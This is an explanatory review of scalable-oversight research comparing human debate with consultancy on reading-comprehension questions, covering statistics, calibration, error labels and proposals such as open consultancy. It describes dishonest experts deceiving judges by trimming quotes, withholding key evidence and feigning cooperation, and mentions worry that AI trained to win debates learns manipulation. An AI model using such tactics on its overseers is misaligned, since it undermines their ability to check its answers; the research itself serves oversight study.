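In consultancy, the judge sees both answers but questions only one expert, the consultant, who argues for an answer chosen at random. The consultant can write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 characters of verified quotes. As in a debate, the judge decides when to stop.

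Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, but its judges can ask follow-up questions, which gives them a better chance of exposing a lie than someone who rates a finished answer. *Open consultancy*, a later proposal, would let the expert choose which answer to defend.

In a consultancy, the judge has to challenge the consultant's claims because there is no opponent to do it. One consultancy concerned the story *Muck Man*, in which doctors can turn people into "changelings" adapted to life on other planets. The question asked for the primary benefit of becoming one. The dishonest consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences.

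After five rounds, the judge gave the "superhuman powers" answer a 75% probability. The judge saw from the numbers on the quotes that there was a gap just before a passage about a law that let convicts earn their freedom by becoming changelings, and asked the consultant to fill it in. The consultant quoted the words on either side but left out seven in the middle. The judge noticed and demanded the complete passage. The missing words said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge then moved to 90% for the correct answer and stayed there.

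This took nine rounds, and the penalty for continuing eight times brought the judge's score down to −0.55. Michael and colleagues chose the transcript because it shows a judge successfully questioning a dishonest consultant, and they say this outcome was unusual. In a debate, an honest opponent could have quoted the missing words.

### What the pilots changed

Michael and colleagues began piloting the debates in autumn 2022, first among themselves and then with members of NYU's debate team. Finalizing the results took nearly a year from then, mostly because the design, website and logistics were complicated.

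In some pilots, the judge couldn't say anything, and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. The debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point, and opponents could bait them into arguing about it again. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. Many of these debates ended too early because honest debaters who knew the story overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who didn't. Irving and Askell had run into much the same problem in their informal debates, and the NYU team solved it the same way, by letting the judge speak.

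The pilots also led to the use of simultaneous openings followed by alternating speeches. If one debater opened first, they could frame the question in their favour. A dishonest debater who went second could also fit a false account of the story around the honest debater's account. Simultaneous openings prevent both problems. Alternating afterwards makes it easier for the debaters to respond to each other and for the judge to follow the argument. OpenAI's debaters had moved simultaneously in every round, but their rules restricted each round to one objection.

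The limits of 750 and 250 characters were a compromise. Debaters didn't always use the extra space when the limits were longer, and they sometimes couldn't make a complete argument when the limits were shorter. Michael and colleagues note that other kinds of questions may need different limits.

The researchers also dropped the original debate proposal's rule that a judge should always vote against a debater caught in a lie. Human debaters misread stories, and a judge often can't tell a mistake from a lie, or even whether a disputed claim is false. They asked judges only to estimate which answer was correct. Most judges still turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie.

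### Who took part

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the research, Michael (2024) said the researchers had hired half of NYU's debaters. Six more participants were members of the research team, three of whom had debated competitively for at least a year. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation.

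Using experienced debaters addresses Irving and Askell's worry that ordinary experts may be poor liars. But it also made the judges unusually good at recognizing debaters' tricks, since they had often defended wrong answers themselves. Their results may be a poor guide to how well a typical person hired to rate AI outputs would do. Another weakness is that the researchers took part knowing what the experiment was meant to test, although the website hid everyone's identity until the feedback was in.

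### Collecting the data

Data collection ran from February to August 2023. Usually two or three people read each story and debated the questions about it, while the others acted as judges. Nobody could judge more than one question about the same story, because they might remember something from an earlier debate. Participants could take their turns at any time, but the researchers also asked debaters to work during set hours each week so that replies would come quickly.

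This didn't always work. In one debate from a random sample that Michael and colleagues published, a new debater took over the honest side partway through. The dishonest debater used their entire second speech to ask whether the judge had considered voting for them because it would make them happy. The judge complained that the debate had taken too long and voted for the honest side. Dishonest debaters who give up like this make honesty look stronger than it would be against a determined liar.

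The researchers also held regular group sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong, once everyone had finished with the story. By then the participants had plenty of practice with human debates, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI debaters. Judges learned to ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned, and to argue for the other answer and see how the consultant responded. Dishonest consultants learned that they could deny having any evidence for the other answer, or offer a little of it to seem cooperative.

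The experiment produced 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, plus 163 sessions in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, served as the debaters or the consultant. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the data through NYU's archive, and the code for the website is also public. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reused the design with trained AI debaters, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reused it for claims about COVID-19.

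The biggest weakness in the comparison is that the researchers didn't randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy throughout the study. They developed consultancy only in June 2023 and added the AI debaters in July, so every session from the first four months was a human debate. The participants also changed between spring and summer with their availability, and some worked much faster than others. A difference between debate and consultancy could therefore partly reflect who was judging or how much practice the judges had.

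Judges started consultancy only after months of judging debates, and it's hard to say which format this favoured. They had less practice with consultancy, which may have made it look worse than it is, but the debate results include their earliest attempts at judging. The sessions also weren't fully independent, because the researchers asked several questions about the same story and sometimes ran more than one debate on the same question. Michael and colleagues later checked their results with a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, but such a model can't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of the date.

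## Judge accuracy in debate and in consultancy

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference, so if the two formats worked equally well, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Debates also took fewer rounds and revealed less of the story. The accuracy gap is the strongest result for debate between people in any of these studies, but it would lose statistical significance if one or two judgments changed, and its size depends on consultants arguing for the wrong answer half of the time.

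### How high the judges could have scored

Even a perfect judge would sometimes have missed the official answer, because some of QuALITY's official answers are debatable or plainly wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling on judge accuracy from feedback forms, on which debaters rated the official answer from 1 (definitely wrong) to 5 (definitely right). Debaters gave a 3, meaning both answers were equally defensible, 10% of the time, a 2 about 1% of the time, and a 1 about 2% of the time. If a judge has an even chance of choosing the official answer on questions rated 3 and misses it on nearly all of those rated lower, the ceiling is about 92.5%.

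The true ceiling may be higher, since people who disagreed with the official answer could often still guess which answer the question's writer intended. If the ceiling is 92.5%, debate closed about 81% of the gap between guessing and the ceiling, and consultancy closed about 56%.

### The same question in both formats

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for one question on which debate worked and consultancy failed. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

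In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance close to the United States. After the first round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. Two rounds later, the honest debater quoted a scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, where it will incriminate them. The judge noticed that this scene came later in the story than the arms sale, and that the dishonest debater hadn't disputed any of it. The judge ended up giving the correct answer a 99% probability.

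In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with real quotations about the Cubans buying arms. No opponent was there to bring up the invoice, and the judge chose that answer. Michael and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that accurate, verified quotes can mislead a judge when no opponent points out the scene that changes what they mean.

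### Length and evidence

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters the experts wrote per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Characters of new quotation per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Information per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The evidence for the difference in rounds (p < 0.0001) is much stronger than the evidence for the difference in accuracy. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, but they are counting rounds, and debaters wrote more per round than consultants did. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so the judge had only about 11% less to read. A debate also needs two experts who know the story. One of the researchers later estimated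 that each human debate took about two hours of people's time in total. Needing a second expert matters less if the experts are copies of an AI system.

The difference in the amount of evidence revealed is larger. An average debate revealed about 970 characters of the story, compared with 1,600 for a consultancy. Quotations made up about 40% of what consultants wrote and 27% of what debaters wrote. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to rely on quotations because the judge has no reason to believe anything else. In a debate, a claim is more believable if the opponent had a chance to refute it and didn't.

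The information figures measure how far the judge moved towards the correct answer. A judge gains one bit by going from 50% to certainty in the correct answer, and loses information by moving towards the wrong one. Judges gained about nine times as much information per round in debate as in consultancy, though both figures are small because losses by confidently wrong judges offset much of what the others gained.

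### Worse than a coin flip

Under the study's scoring rule, a judge who assigns each answer a 50% probability and stops at the first opportunity scores −1. Judges averaged −1.24 in consultancy, so they would have scored higher by ignoring the consultant.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for continuing. A judge who goes four rounds continues three times and loses 0.15 points in total. Without that deduction, the average is still about −1.09, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

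The rest comes from confident mistakes. A judge who reports 95% confidence scores 0.93 points above the coin flip when right and 3.32 points below it when wrong. A judge who always reports 95% therefore has to be right 78% of the time to match the coin flip, but judges in the consultancies were right only 74% of the time.

Less confident judges would hardly have gained anything either. With the same accuracy, a judge who questioned the consultant for four rounds and always reported 74% confidence in the chosen answer would have averaged a score of −0.83 before the penalty and −0.98 after it. Questioning did help judges pick the right answer more often than chance, but the penalty Michael and colleagues set for each round offset nearly all of that benefit.

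### A difference of one judgment

The paper gives rounded percentages instead of the number of wrong judgments, but we can infer that 24 were wrong in debate and 25 in consultancy. The frequencies in its error analysis are multiples of 1/24 for debates and 1/25 for consultancies. These counts match the accuracy figures, since 24 wrong out of 154 is 15.6% and 25 wrong out of 96 is 26.0%.

The usual test for two proportions pools all 250 sessions, of which 49, or 19.6%, ended with a wrong judgment. If the format made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two error rates would be

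√(0.196 × 0.804 × (1/154 + 1/96)) = 0.052

The observed gap of 0.105 is 2.03 times its standard error, which gives p = 0.043. Small changes to the data or the test can raise p above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

| Version of the comparison | p |
|---|---|
| As reported | 0.043 |
| One more wrong debate | 0.059 |
| One fewer wrong consultancy | 0.066 |
| As reported, with a continuity correction | 0.063 |

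The continuity correction is a common adjustment that makes a significant result less likely when samples are small. The paper's appendix lists 155 debates, while the main text has 154. If the extra debate ended with a wrong judgment, including it would raise p to 0.056.

Changing one judge's answer moves the p-value from 0.043 to 0.059, which barely weakens the evidence for an advantage. The size of the advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 percentage points. If the true difference were exactly the one observed, a repeat of the study at the same size would give a significant result only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 230 sessions of each kind.

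### Judges and stories that appear more than once

The test also assumes that the 250 sessions were independent, but they came from 19 people and often shared stories. There were on average 2.9 debates per story used in debates and 1.9 consultancies per story used in consultancies. If sessions with the same judge or story tend to end the same way, the data contain less information than 250 independent sessions would. Even a small loss could matter, because p exceeds 0.05 if the sessions are equivalent to fewer than about 234 independent ones.

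Michael and colleagues looked for this kind of clustering. If some stories were easier than others, outcomes would vary less within a story than across the whole dataset. They found almost no sign of this. The variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall for debates, and 0.19 within stories and 0.20 overall for consultancies. This is reassuring, although two or three sessions per story give only a rough estimate.

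Judges clearly differed in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their debates right, and one of the researchers said in a later forum discussion that both were members of the research team. Without those 36 debates, accuracy would be 80%, which shows how much a few participants could affect the average. The 80% figure isn't a fair estimate of accuracy in debate, because removing the best judges after seeing the results is bound to lower it, and the same two people also judged other formats.

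To deal with this, Michael and colleagues fitted a model that lets judges differ both in overall skill and in how well they do in each format. Judges were still less accurate in consultancy than in debate (p = 0.0487). The model gives a typical judge about an 86% chance of being right in a debate and 75% in a consultancy, very close to the raw results.

The model doesn't account for the story, the date or who argued. The consultancies started months after the debates. If the people arguing for wrong answers were more persuasive that summer, consultancy would look worse even if the judges were as skilled as before.

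### Is ten points a lot?

One reader of the paper's abstract on an online forum called it effectively a negative result, because 84% accuracy against 74% seemed a small effect for a method that is supposed to make honesty win. The study had four conditions, two of them with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and only one pair differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04). Four conditions allow six comparisons, and if the researchers had treated all six as equally important, a standard correction would have required a p-value below about 0.008. The reader accepted that human debates finished faster and was glad somebody had run the study.

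Some of the researchers had put the two null results of 2022 in the titles of their papers. This makes it hard to believe the same reader's other suspicion, that academic incentives had pushed the group to present whatever they found as good news.

One of the researchers replied that they had planned the comparison between human debate and human consultancy as their main one and expected a difference there, so they hadn't corrected for the other comparisons. This is a reasonable defence, though readers have to take the researchers' word for what they expected.

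The researcher also explained why debate might show only a small benefit in this experiment even if it is a good method. The experts' only advantage was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and debate should help more when the gap in knowledge is wider. Consultancy is also a fairly strong alternative when a patient judge can question the consultant for as long as they like. The researcher thought the result was best understood as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, which is why the experiment penalized judges for every extra round.

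A second researcher argued that careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, and guessed that debate accuracy could reach at least 90%. Mistakes in consultancy seemed harder to fix because the consultant had outmanoeuvred the judge. If that's right, the ten-point gap understates the difference between the formats. But the prediction assumes that both judges and debaters make fewer mistakes. Dishonest debaters would also improve, which might cancel out some of the gain in accuracy.

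The replies explain why debate could be working well even if the effect is small, but they don't make the measured effect any more certain. Based on these 250 sessions, debate probably beats this kind of consultancy, by an amount that could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

### If the consultant were right more often

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. They have to say enough to look honest, which gives the judge something to question. Another forum reader found the 40% figure strangely low, reasoning that a consultant who refused to answer anything would leave the judge to guess and so should win half of the time. But the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending, and a consultant who won't argue for it is obviously hiding something.

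Judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If half of the consultants were honest, judges were right about 88% of the time with those consultants. They would then have sided with the consultant about 64% of the time, which is somewhat too trusting, and about three-quarters of their mistakes would have come in sessions with a dishonest consultant.

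This makes the 74% figure depend heavily on how often the consultant lies. Suppose the consultant is right with probability *q* and judges behave as they did in the study. Their accuracy would be

0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.28*q*

This reaches debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86.

| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy of judges who question the consultant | Accuracy of judges who always believe the consultant |
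|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 86% | 84% | 86% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

The last column also shows that once the consultant is right more than about 83% of the time, judges would do better to accept every answer than to question it, because their doubts would lead them to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. If the consultant were right 84% of the time, judges who accepted every answer would be as accurate as the judges in this study's debates.

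These break-even points are rough. If there were 48 consultants of each kind, the first would be closer to 89% than 86% when calculated from the nearest whole numbers of mistakes. Judges who knew the consultant was usually right would also trust the consultant more, which would help with honest answers and hurt with wrong ones. A consultant who is wrong only occasionally is likely to be wrong about hard questions, where the judge is least likely to notice, whereas dishonest consultants in the study were given easy questions as often as hard ones.

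### Why keep an even split?

Michael and colleagues wanted consultancy to start from the same position as debate, in which the judge has no reason to favour either answer. One of them explained why in the comments on *Open consultancy*, the 2024 post that proposed letting the expert choose a side. If a model that chooses its own side is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% just by agreeing with it, which isn't possible in a debate between assigned sides. The researchers wanted to measure how much the judge learned, but comparing these two scores would mostly measure how much the judge knew at the start.

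An even split also makes a difference between the methods easier to detect, because neither can add much when the judge already has an answer that is 90% likely to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that an even split also produces as many sessions with a wrong expert as with a right one, so researchers can study both equally well. The researcher in the comments added that people supervising a fairly reliable model would probably concentrate on the cases where it is likely to be wrong, and there the odds would be closer to even.

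Consultancy is a useful test of whether adding an opponent helps a judge who doesn't know whom to believe. The researcher said they had never meant anyone to use consultancy in practice. Fabien Roger, who wrote the post, accepted it as a baseline for finding out what makes debate work, but he thought researchers deciding how best to use an expert who might be lying should compare debate with the strongest simple alternative.

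### Letting the adviser choose

In Roger's alternative, the expert picks one of the two answers and writes a justification for it. A judge who isn't an expert rates how likely the answer is to be right, and the expert's training rewards a high rating. After training, people ask the expert a new question and simply accept the answer it picks.

Roger argues that if the best case for a true answer is usually more convincing than the best case for a false one, an expert who can choose which side to defend and wants high ratings has to choose the truth. This would apply even to an AI system that would prefer to mislead people.

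Roger also describes situations in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge reads only Spanish, and the expert doesn't know this and has to quote from texts that are mostly in other languages. In most debates, the judge would understand neither side's quotes and would have to guess. But the expert in an open consultancy would always defend the true answer, in case the judge could read the text. Random errors by the judge ruin individual debates, but an expert who has learned what convinces the judge on average can ignore them. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with proper training, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

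One critic replied that the argument assumes true claims are easier to defend than false ones, which is the advantage debate was invented to provide. Someone could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw either one alone might accept it, but would have a better chance of choosing correctly after seeing both, with each side attacking the other. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones when nobody answers them, an expert who may choose a side can choose the false one every time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AI systems, but thought only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter. The NYU researcher objected that debaters could choose their answers too, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate.

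Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both open formats at Google DeepMind, with language models in every role. They used nine sets of questions, including QuALITY, and judges that were mostly weaker than the experts. When the experts' sides were assigned at random, debate beat consultancy on every set. This supports the direction of the NYU result, though not its size. Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline because consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

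They also compared judges who saw a debate with judges who answered without help. On questions about a hidden text, debate helped all but the weakest judge. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where judges could see everything the debaters saw, it helped little or not at all. The NYU study did not test its human judges without help.

For the open formats, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen itself. In each debate, they labelled as the *protagonist* the side that was defending the answer it would have chosen. The consultant's own answer was right for 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions that included images.

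On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. But they were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy mostly reflected the consultant's and their judging added little. In open debate, judges agreed with the protagonist less often and so missed some correct answers, but they were much better at noticing when the protagonist was wrong. Noticing wrong answers matters more for training, because a judge who approves right and wrong answers equally often doesn't reward the model for choosing the right ones.

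In their forum post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues note that they revised two charts of these results on 11 July 2024, after publication, which raised the accuracy of open consultancy. A comment by Roger had led them to discover that their code was mistakenly selecting transcripts by the answer the weaker judge would have given instead of the consultant's answer.

Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken. He sees it as a way to get a model to report what it believes, and it can't correct a false belief. His main question was whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for what it believes, but Kenton and colleagues hadn't trained their models to persuade. They also hadn't told the judges that the consultant would have chosen its answer freely, or which debater was the protagonist, because the transcripts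 came from assigned roles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) moves closer to real training by having a weaker judge assess an answer that a stronger model actually gave, with debate, with consultancy or with the answer alone.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 participants to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them, and told the participants that it was correct most of the time but not always. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, and then everyone could talk to it freely. Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

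## Judges' confidence and the causes of their errors

Accuracy figures don't distinguish a judge who barely leans towards the wrong answer from one who is certain of it, or show why either was wrong. Michael and colleagues also recorded how confident the judges were and read the transcript of every wrong verdict to look for causes. Transcripts can show how a debater misled a judge, but deciding what caused a mistake is partly a matter of opinion, and there were only 49 mistakes.

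### How well confidence matched accuracy

A well-calibrated judge is right about as often as their stated confidence implies. For example, about 70% of the verdicts they give with 70% confidence should be correct.

Michael and colleagues measured this with *expected calibration error*. They sorted verdicts by confidence into ranges of ten percentage points, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each range, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more verdicts. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts at 95% confidence and gets eight right, then gives ten more at 65% and gets seven right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.10.

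For judges' final verdicts, the calibration error was 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Both figures slightly overstate the judges' miscalibration, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy when a confidence range contains few verdicts. If the verdicts were spread evenly over the five ranges from 50% to 100%, perfectly calibrated judges would show an average error of about 0.06 over 154 debates and 0.07 over 96 consultancies. The paper doesn't test whether the difference between the two formats is statistically significant.

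The researchers had too few final verdicts to measure accuracy at each level of confidence, so they plotted the judges' probabilities from every round. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. These curves give more weight to long sessions and include earlier probabilities that didn't affect anyone's score.

Judges were also overconfident in their final verdicts. When they ended a debate at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, so they made more than twice as many mistakes as their confidence implied. The study's scoring rule penalizes this heavily. A judge who is right 88% of the time but always reports 99% would average −0.81 before the penalty for continuing, compared with −0.53 for reporting 88%. The difference is larger than the penalty for five extra rounds.

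Faulty questions may explain some of these mistakes, but judges knew the questions could contain errors, so a careful judge could have allowed for them.

Michael and colleagues hoped that a judge who couldn't follow a complicated argument would at least report low confidence, so that nobody would rely on the verdict. This would limit the damage from the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. The safeguard doesn't work if judges are overconfident when they feel most certain, because those are the verdicts people would act on.

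A judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated when half of the answers are correct, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones are correct. When GPT-4 played the debaters, judges were better calibrated across all rounds than in the human debates, apparently because so many of their probabilities stayed between 50% and 60%.

Two later studies with AI debaters found that people are better calibrated after a debate than after a consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports this for claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and Khan and colleagues report it for QuALITY. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, but they couldn't report more than 95% confidence, so they had little opportunity to make the NYU judges' most damaging mistake.

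### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Four of the NYU researchers, all of whom had also debated and judged, labelled the causes of each wrong verdict. The paper gives percentages, and the counts here are calculated by applying them to the 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
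| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped too early, after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
| Question or official answer was wrong | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
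| Judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Honest side said something false and got caught | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question depended on a slight difference in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Session was hard to follow | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |

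The percentages add up to more than 100% because a verdict could have several labels. Wrong verdicts averaged 2.4 labels each in debates and 1.7 in consultancies. The paper's abstract attributes 46% of the errors in debate to mistakes by the honest debater, but better honest debaters might not have won all 11 of those debates, because in some of them the judge may also have overlooked an argument the honest debater did make.

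The table also shows each problem's share of the mistakes, not how often it arose. Honest debaters lost after failing to present important evidence in 11 of 154 debates, or 7%. If about half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, then 13 of roughly 48, or more than a quarter, fooled the judge while hiding key evidence.

The researchers labelled only the wrong verdicts, so it's hard to tell which of these behaviours caused mistakes. In a randomly sampled debate about *The Five Hells of Orion*, the judge had to decide whether a prisoner and his alien captor had both felt excitement or both felt alarm. The judge reasoned that somebody in a cell wouldn't be excited, stopped after one round with 99% confidence in alarm, and was right. If judges who stopped this early were usually right, stopping early might not be much of a problem. The paper also doesn't report how often two people reading the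 same transcript chose the same labels.

### A debate that ended after one round

The story *The Avenger* opens with Robert, a superhuman built to fight alien invaders, describing how he killed Peter, one of the scientists who created him. The question was what we can understand about this scene by the end of the passage. The correct answer was that Robert is logical but feels emotional about the killing, and the wrong one was that cold logic has won him over completely.

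The honest debater quoted Robert describing an emptiness inside him and a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted him calling himself a being of logic who doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy or love.

The judge complained that the honest debater was relying on early information, even though the question was about the opening scene. They added that they wouldn't normally decide after one round, but that there probably wouldn't be any follow-up. They stopped there and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability.

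The judge decided before either debater had replied to the other, and nobody had asked the dishonest debater why a being of pure logic would cry. A second round would have lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points, while the wrong verdict scored −1.74. Michael and colleagues describe the verdict as highly confident, but the judge was only 70% sure and had good reason to continue.

They thought this kind of mistake was fairly easy to fix, for instance by making judges wait another round. In a third of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or right after a change of mind.

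### Getting evidence out of a consultant

Judges told the researchers that consultancies felt much harder than debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or withholding something from the story. In a consultancy, the judge has to ask for the missing evidence without knowing what it is or whether it exists.

The *Muck Man* consultancy shows how much persistence this can take. After the fourth round, the judge asked whether people who become changelings usually want to. The dishonest consultant replied that it was always voluntary and quoted a law requiring informed consent. The quotation described the law accurately but didn't answer the question. The consultant later cut the seven words that answered it from another quotation, and the judge didn't see them until the eighth round.

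The judge got the missing words by listing the gaps between quotations in order of importance. After the consultant's incomplete reply, the judge had already raised the probability of the correct answer from 35% to 60%, before seeing the missing words.

One judge tried hard to test a consultant's answer about Pashkov's arms sale in *The Cool War* but was still misled. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats. The consultant admitted that the Cubans had been arrested with the arms but said the scapegoat answer would be hard to argue for. This made the consultant seem cooperative, and the judge moved to 70% confidence in the consultant's answer, which was wrong.

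The consultant had already mentioned, in ordinary text, that Pashkov slipped the Cubans' invoice into his pocket, but never said that Pashkov later left it in a stolen car to incriminate them. The judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500, neither of which contained the scene with the car.

After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and wrote that the consultant might be hiding evidence. The consultant was hiding evidence, so the judge's caution was well calibrated, but the judge scored −1.82, below the −1 for asking nothing.

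### Would more skilled debaters help?

Michael and colleagues infer from the most common error label in each format that debate should become more accurate as debaters improve, because a more skilled honest debater would miss less evidence. They expect consultancy to become less accurate as consultants improve, because a more skilled consultant would be better at hiding evidence. When people replaced GPT-4 in these roles, judge accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant.

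The researchers acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, but the error labels provide very little evidence of how much. The researchers labelled only debates that the honest side lost, so they were bound to find mistakes by honest debaters. Dishonest debaters lost the other 130 debates, and some may have missed a chance to win.

A dishonest debater's missed chances would be hard to find anyway. A researcher would have to invent a good lie that the debater could have told, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have refuted it. Good quotations that an honest debater overlooked are easier to identify because they are in the story.

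In a randomly sampled debate about the story *Volpla*, the dishonest debater had to argue that a scientist lied to his son because explaining a joke ruins it. The correct answer was that the scientist's joke required him to keep the full extent of his experiment secret. The judge decided that even the dishonest debater's own evidence pointed to secrecy. It is unclear whether a more skilled liar could have found better evidence or whether the story contained none.

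Michael and colleagues say that human debaters may have failed to discover a strong dishonest strategy, or may have given up too easily. If so, judges were accurate partly because the dishonest debaters argued poorly. The researchers thought that testing this might require capable AI debaters under much more pressure to win.

Khan and colleagues later found that AI judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as AI consultants did. They also reviewed their human judges' wrong verdicts and found that the most common causes were much the same as at NYU. In debates, the debater with the correct answer argued weakly, usually because of poorly chosen quotes. In consultancies, a consultant defending the wrong answer didn't give the judge the key quotes.

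### Differences between judges

The top half of the NYU judges were each right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged. The two authors who got all 36 of their debates right did worse in the other formats.

A perfect record over 36 debates is surprising even for excellent judges. If the quality of the questions limits accuracy to about 92.5%, a judge at that limit would have only a 6% chance of getting all 36 right. The two authors may have been lucky in which questions they judged. They may also have been good at guessing which answer the question's writer had in mind, and so got some faulty questions right.

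The statistical model that compared the formats also estimated how much judges differed in accuracy. Its estimates imply that about two-thirds of judges would be between 79% and 90% accurate in debates, and between 60% and 86% accurate in consultancies. The wider range in consultancies fits the transcripts, since a judge there has to do work that an opposing debater would otherwise do. But it is weak evidence that individual skill matters more in consultancy, because the model adds any extra variation in consultancy to the variation it estimates for debate, and so could not have shown judges differing less in consultancy.

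### Punishing lies

The NYU judges usually turned against debaters they caught lying, although the rules didn't require it. This norm may have come partly from competitive debate, which most of the participants had done, and partly from the group's feedback sessions, which were partly meant to help everyone settle on better norms.

The norm usually helps the honest side, but it hurt that side in a debate about *Stalemate in Space*. The correct answer was that Perat, a powerful official, trusted a woman, Evelyn, because she had fooled him. The wrong answer was that he had manipulated her by probing her true consciousness. The honest debater began with good evidence, a quote in which Perat accepts Evelyn at face value because of the false memories she has supplied.

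The dishonest debater then said that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father. The honest debater lied in response, claiming that another woman had fired the gun while Evelyn watched. This moved the judge to 75% for the correct answer. The dishonest debater spent the next two rounds arguing that Evelyn and Perat were the only people on the balcony, and the honest debater couldn't produce any evidence of the other woman. The judge ended at 99% for the wrong answer.

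Judges could also mistake an error for a lie. In a debate about the story *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater said some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter, when the thief had hidden them on Mars. The dishonest debater pointed this out, and the honest debater admitted reading the passage too quickly. The location made little difference to either answer, but the judge called the mistake the second flat-out lie and said it alone was enough to vote for the other side. The judge gave the wrong answer a 90% probability.

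How much a judge should hold a false statement against a debater depends on how often honest debaters make them. Suppose judges catch 40% of dishonest debaters saying something false, but also 10% of honest ones. An undecided judge who catches a debater should then be 80% confident in the other side. A judge who jumps to 99% will be wrong far more often than they expect.

Michael and colleagues expect the norm to become more useful as debaters improve, because a skilled honest debater should rarely misread a story or need to lie. In his 2024 talk, Michael suggested a similar norm to answer the worry that training AI systems to win debates would teach them to manipulate people. Judges would accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, and the opposing debater would help enforce the rules. In the debate about Evelyn, the dishonest debater enforced the norm, and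 the judge ended up further from the truth.

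## Human judges with AI debaters

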